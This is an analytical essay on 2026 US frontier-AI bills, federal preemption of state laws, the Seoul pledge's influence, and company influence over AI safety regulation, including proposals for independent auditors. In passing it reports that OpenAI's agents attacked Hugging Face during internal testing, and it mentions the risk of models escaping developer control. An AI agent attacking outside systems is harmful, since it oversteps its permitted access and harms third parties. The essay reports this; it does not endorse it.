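Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing or substantially modifying it. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine the model's abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. President Trump's June order offers developers a similar review but rules out making it compulsory.

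Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. That argument is persuasive for weapons, where the most useful knowledge is secret. The bill's weakness is that the developer may go ahead if the agency misses its deadline, so understaffing could reduce the review to a waiting period. Like any check at the point of release, the review would also miss internal tests such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

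#### The outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would include compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Maloy added that the bill would have outsiders check the companies' work. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different proposal, which would have a federal standards agency set up a process for testing models.

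The outline is close to the FRONTIER Act on most points. The main difference is that Jacobs calls the outline "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

### Preemption

Supporters of preemption want one national rule because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Opponents point out that states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress hasn't.

Congress has rejected federal preemption of state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An executive order can't cancel a state's law, but President Trump used one in December 2025 to put pressure on states, ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from those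 whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build models, and in return the largest developers would face federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good as written.

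The FRONTIER Act, which they split off from that draft, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. State laws that protect children or govern how people use AI would remain. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

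Replacing those three state laws with the federal bill might be a fair exchange, because the bill requires more than any of them. Its audits would be similar to those Illinois has planned, and its penalties grow daily. But developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. Unless preemption were also delayed until then, there could be months when neither state nor federal duties applied. States would also be unable to improve on the federal rules if Congress failed to update them.

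### After the November elections

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also add audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

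A majority isn't enough to pass such a law, though, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the Democrats are four short. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If every member voted, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Trump has called for self-policing and objected to anything that might hold the industry back, so any such law in the next two years will probably need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

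The bills of the old Congress also expire when it ends in early January. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte still hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a full House vote in December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas might become law, and had not settled whether to override the states. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, alongside more radical ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists, and a plan by Ted Lieu to require companies to keep the ability to shut down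 their systems.

The states may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. As of December 2026, no federal law stops them from passing their own versions of SB 53.

### Did the pledge prepare the ground?

Supporters of voluntary commitments predicted that they would lead to laws, and the wording of the American laws is the best evidence that they were right. The Seoul pledge asked companies to set thresholds, assess models against them, apply safeguards, secure model weights, assign responsibility and explain how they involved outsiders. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework that covers each of these items. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the earlier federal draft borrowed heavily from the state laws, so the form of the framework seems to have passed from the companies to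 the pledge, then to the states and then to Congress. Legislators didn't have to invent a safety framework, and developers couldn't easily argue that one was impossible when several had already published theirs.

The pledge included a promise to halt, whereas the FRONTIER Act only requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. A company that chooses to include a promise to halt in this framework must keep it, but it can remove the promise later.

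The Seoul pledge can't have caused the EU AI Act's duties for powerful models, because EU negotiators agreed on those duties in December 2023, five months before the pledge. Experts wrote the Act's code of practice between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, when they could learn from frameworks that several companies had already published. Voluntary practice helped to fill in the details of the law.

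California's first attempt, SB 1047, also predates the Seoul summit. When it was introduced in February 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own frameworks, and the bill already required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The idea of putting company frameworks into law therefore owes more to the first companies that wrote them than to the summit. The Seoul pledge may still have helped politically between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, because it let legislators present the new law as holding companies to their promises, but nobody can say whether SB 53 would have failed without it.

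The two host countries give the claim little support. South Korea's law came seven months after the pledge, but it requires companies to report to a minister rather than publish frameworks with thresholds. Britain did more than any other government to bring the pledge about, so one would expect a law there if pledges reliably led to legislation, but it has none.

The frameworks also had the less welcome effect of helping to limit what the laws require. Every law in the table lets the company choose its own threshold, as the pledge did, and all three American state laws omit the ban on releasing dangerous models that legislators in California and New York had tried to enact. Governors may have rejected those bans for other reasons, such as the difficulty of defining an unreasonable risk. But once companies had accepted frameworks that they could write and revise themselves, a law requiring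 the same thing was the easiest to pass.

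## Company influence over AI safety

Companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and several legislatures then required much the same practice. Critics of the Seoul pledge had worried about this kind of influence. After the summit, experts and campaigners told Computer Weekly that narrow corporate interests dominated the field of AI safety.

Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data, made the broadest claim about company influence. He said that companies shape academic research through their funding and through access to computing power that only they have. As a result, AI experts have learned to see the technology from a limited set of perspectives, and the new government safety institutes were hoping to hire many of their staff from industry. He called this an "insidious and pervasive form of [regulatory] capture".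 He thinks it favors technical questions about models over "socio-technical" ones about how AI affects people where they encounter it.

Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute largely agreed. She said that many talented people in the field would be thrilled to work for the common interest, but that there was no independent funding for them to do so. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute was more concerned about who took part. Trade unions and civil society had been poorly represented at Bletchley and, he said, still were in Seoul. They also had little contact with the leaders of the safety institutes and little presence on the institutes' boards.

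IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, also reported that civil society had "minimal representation" in Seoul, but that companies had sent lawyers instead of their chief executives. The influence Cantwell-Corn describes starts years before a summit, when researchers choose a subject and look for funding, so it doesn't depend on who attends.

### What would count as capture

Companies may like a rule that is also good for the public, so their approval doesn't prove regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic has to explain what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

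Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy how regulatory capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academia and 9 information management. Seven mentioned companies' status among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media. These figures reflect the concerns of a small group of experts and don't measure how much any of these channels has changed a law.

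The complaint about corporate domination combines at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies write the rules | Provisions that disappear after companies lobby, or that match company drafts | Laws that pass despite company opposition |
| Companies fund the research | A large share of funding, and friendlier findings from the researchers who receive it | Funded and independent researchers reaching the same findings |
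| Companies hold the evidence | Important questions that outsiders can't answer without a company's permission | Regulators obtaining records by right |
| Companies employ the experts | Figures on hiring, and officials who favour former or future employers | Former employees who are as strict as anyone else |
| Companies choose which risks count | Research and rules that neglect harms outside the companies' own lists | Governments acting on harms the companies left out |

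### Money, people and evidence

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) shows that industry's share of AI research has grown. About 21% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

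These figures are old, but later ones show the same pattern. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. It also found that universities still produced more of the most highly cited papers, so academics continue to produce influential research even though they have largely stopped building frontier models. None of these figures is specific to safety, where the balance could be different.

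It is easier to show that companies pay for research than to show that the money changes the findings. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, among AI professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. It did not show that these professors reached different conclusions from their colleagues. In medicine, where researchers have tested this directly, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues combined many comparisons of drug and device studies and found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results. Nobody has published a comparable study of AI safety research. Such a study would be worth doing, and could compare how often company-funded and independent testers report that a model's safeguards failed.

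The careers of officials give some support to the claim about experts. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American government, by contrast, has treated such a background as disqualifying. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had worked for Anthropic. This avoided a possible conflict of interest, but the next director resigned after about three months, leaving the centre with an acting head.

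The claim that companies control the evidence is probably the strongest of the five. Critics couldn't establish which model Google was running in February 2026, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve what METR published about GPT-5. The European Commission can now demand documents and access to models, so the claim is less true in Europe than it was at the time of the Seoul summit.

### Which risks count

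Critics disagree about which risks the companies prefer. Cantwell-Corn thought that discussions of AI safety had focused too much on speculative dangers, and was pleased that Seoul gave more room to known harms. Gondwe (2026) makes a similar argument in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Google proposes a new institution for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law. Gondwe objects that existing law depends on identifying a particular act, an injured person and someone responsible. A chatbot that summarises a local newspaper's reporting may take away its readers and advertising without clearly copying any one article.

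Others accuse the companies of saying too little about catastrophe. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* criticized the five-page introduction to OpenAI's early 2025 policy submission for never mentioning AI risks. By 2026, OpenAI was warning the public about the dangers of its own models.

So the companies have not consistently favoured either kind of risk. They may emphasise whichever suits current politics, or they may have learned from the incidents of 2026. They also have not been alone in deciding which risks get attention. The EU's list of systemic risks includes manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and eight American states are suing OpenAI over harm to children and other vulnerable users.

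### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying is better documented than the influence of research money. In 2024, Meta lobbied against California's SB 1047, arguing that its requirements were too broad, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade group, without having to defend that position under their own names. In 2025, two such groups, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Amazon, Google and Meta among the companies that both groups represent.

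Both bills lost their ban on releasing dangerous models, one through a veto and the other through the governor's amendments. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case that this was capture is plausible but incomplete. The industry clearly wanted the change and worked for it. It is harder to show that the industry caused it, because the governors had other reasons to hesitate. People also still disagree about whether the public interest required such a ban.

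Companies have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

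Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and later withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The remaining $40 million is more than the roughly $26 million Meta reported spending on all federal lobbying in 2025.

Spending on this scale shows how much companies care about the rules, but it has not reliably gotten them what they want. The Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry supported, and California passed SB 53 over OpenAI's opposition.

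### The companies' proposals for their own regulation

In 2026 several developers published detailed plans for how governments should regulate them. These plans are more useful than general safety statements for judging the charge that companies dominate AI safety, because readers can check who would choose the auditor, who would see the auditor's report and who could stop a release.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

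Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, after Politico reported on it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the underlying framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly.

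The draft bill would make it hard for the government to stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order and defend it afterwards.

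Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. CNA reports that the draft would prohibit every other agency from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to block models "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and if Cimino's is right, the draft needs clearer wording.

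The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials almost no power to write further rules and its emergency power is narrower. He thought it improved on the Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information.

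Mowshowitz was much more critical and accused Anthropic of putting its business interests first. He did welcome one provision, which would let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Cimino said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants and that the company would revise the section on state laws.

#### Google's regulatory organisation

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Industry representatives would sit on its board beside independent directors. Before releasing a significantly new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework and applied suitable testing standards. Auditors would check each year whether the developer had kept to the framework. Once FARO had adopted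 technical standards, developers might have to submit the models themselves to outside audits.

Google's plan would favour the audited company through three protections. Auditors would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", so they might never see, for example, an internal message in which an engineer objected to a release. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would go to FARO in confidence. Google's own summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary".

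In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published a somewhat stricter version. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent experts would hold a majority on the board. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, the models would have to pass the tests before developers could sell them in the United States.

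Both plans use FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, as a model. Kahn describes complaints that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. A former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label, in a year when FINRA had applied the label to none. SLCG advises law firms that bring cases against brokers, so it has an interest too.

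Industry regulators like FINRA answer to a government agency. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies intend to set up a similar body without government oversight. Stan's outlet had not verified the report. According to the report, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but the administration couldn't agree on an executive order, so it is poor evidence that they set out to avoid government oversight. The body would still set testing standards and certify auditors, which would give the companies influence over who may audit them.

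#### OpenAI's agenda

OpenAI's position has changed more than the others'. In early 2025, according to Transformer, it asked for protection from state laws on frontier security in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government, and said it did not want compulsory tests. It opposed SB 53 later that year. By 2026, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), it wanted every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. SB 53 already required two of these three when OpenAI opposed it.

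OpenAI wants state laws to lead towards a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be the government's main testing body, but doesn't say whether the centre should be able to halt a release.

#### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few large competitors writing them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls their plans a "cartel" and compares them to the credit-rating system. In 1975 the American securities regulator gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Companies paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and 25 years later there were still only three agencies. They then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

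Gomez leaves out that the regulator recognised several more agencies in between, and that mergers cut the number back to three. But his main comparison is sound, because Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay the evaluators who judge them.

*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez also objected to relaxing antitrust law for AI safety, and wanted solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry. Cohere has its own reasons to resist an American standard, because it markets itself as an alternative to American developers. When the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June, Cohere received a "huge number" of enquiries, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

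### Telling self-interest from expertise

Every company in this dispute stands to gain from its own proposal, so dismissing interested parties would mean dismissing all of them. A self-interested company can also be right, so examining each provision is more useful than guessing at the motive behind it.

One test of a company's objection is whether a narrower provision would meet its stated concern. Google wants confidential audit reports to protect security and intellectual property. A public report with the sensitive passages removed would protect both, and the FRONTIER Act requires one. Google also wants to let companies correct problems before a report is final, which is reasonable, but the report could describe both the problem and the correction. If a company opposed even these narrower versions, one could fairly suspect that it also wanted to avoid embarrassment.

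Asking people who have similar knowledge but less to gain also helps. Bullock, who doesn't work for a developer, thought that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. That makes Anthropic's narrow blocking power easier to defend. The same test works less well for the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Cimino says Anthropic took the threshold from California law, which gives it a public origin but doesn't explain why it is the right level for an order to stop a model.

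A company's reasons for changing its position are harder to determine. OpenAI may have come to support audits because its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it expected stricter laws and preferred to help write them, or both. A legislature can avoid having to decide which explanation is right by putting the new position into law while the company still holds it.

### Three replies to the charge

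Defenders of industry's role say that outsiders lack the access and skill to do this work. The argument about access is partly circular, because companies decide who gets it. Some outsiders do have the skill, since METR and Redwood Research found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems once OpenAI let them look. But there may not be enough people with that skill to examine every developer, and many of them would earn far more working for a developer.

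Companies also disagree with one another. Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it, and Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 while Meta fought it. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter in July supporting open-weight models. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Meta's proposals don't mention outside audits.

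These disagreements give legislators competing sources of expertise, and rival companies have good reason to expose each other's weak arguments. But competitors can still share interests. They might all prefer to choose their own auditors, for example.

Public institutes now test frontier models, which is the best answer to the claim that companies hold all the evidence. In 2024, the British and American institutes published results that embarrassed Anthropic. However, the institutes depend on companies to invite them, and the American one has had little stability. They show that governments can build their own expertise if they fund it and protect it from political disputes.

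### When binding rules suit incumbents

Companies can capture binding rules as well as voluntary commitments, although capture is often cited as an argument for binding rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. For instance, a licence requirement may protect firms that already have a licence.

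The AI proposals mostly avoid the simplest version of this problem. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act apply their heaviest duties only to very large developers, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics. But the proposals could still benefit incumbents in less obvious ways. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, open or closed-weight. A body funded by the leading laboratories could then decide whether Americans may use a free Chinese competitor. Even if it had good safety reasons to refuse, the laboratories would profit from the refusal, so they should have no part in the decision.

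Google suggests that other countries could automatically accept models that FARO has verified. This would save a small country the cost of testing, but a company that influenced FARO's standards would also influence the rules in countries whose citizens had no say in them.

A law can also protect established companies by preventing stricter laws. If Congress overrode state rules and gave officials no power to update the federal ones, developers would be bound by law but face less risk of strict regulation than before.

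### Reducing the dependence

#### Public money

Cantwell-Corn wants governments to build expertise that doesn't rely on company funding. Britain took a step in that direction in Seoul, where it announced £8.5 million for research on AI's effects on society. Ahmed and colleagues estimated that American civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, when companies worldwide spent over $340 billion. The company figure covers far more than research, but no government is likely to close a gap of that size.

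Testing a model costs far less than building one, if the developer provides access. Even so, public programmes have struggled to operate without company support. The American government's pilot scheme to give academics computing power has relied partly on donations from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Anthropic and Amazon are among the backers of a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

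A compulsory levy would raise money from developers without letting them choose who receives it. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees paid by the makers of drugs, medical devices and other regulated products, but these companies don't sit on a board that runs the agency. Critics still worry that it has become too eager to please them.

#### Auditors that companies don't choose

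The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. This overlooks the public institutes but accurately describes most private testing.

An experiment in India offers unusually good evidence for this kind of reform. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely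 that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The researchers made all these changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Auditing AI would also be harder. A technician can measure a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and one that needs months to learn a developer's systems would lose much of that knowledge if it switched developers every year.

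Politics may be a bigger obstacle to random assignment than practicality. In 2010, Congress asked the securities regulator to study a system that would assign credit-rating agencies to new securities, so that issuers couldn't pick the most generous agency. The regulator never introduced such a system. Pielemeier and colleagues credit Anthropic with suggesting random assignment for AI. Anthropic apparently left the idea out of the draft bill, since Cimino wrote in October that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

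#### Seats for affected groups

Davies wanted civil society on the boards of the safety institutes, and Cantwell-Corn wanted a role for the workers who will have to use AI or may lose out because of it. Civil society groups and workers could raise harms that engineers overlook, such as an automated system that assigns shifts unfairly. But a board seat is of limited use to a member who can't see confidential test results or pay for technical advice, and the other members can outvote one or two critics.

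Someone also has to decide who speaks for the public. Patient groups often do this in medicine, but McCoy and colleagues reported in 2017 that at least 83% of the 104 large American groups they examined took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. AI developers could fund community groups in the same way. A board that reserves seats for the public would therefore need to pay those members itself and require them to disclose any industry funding.
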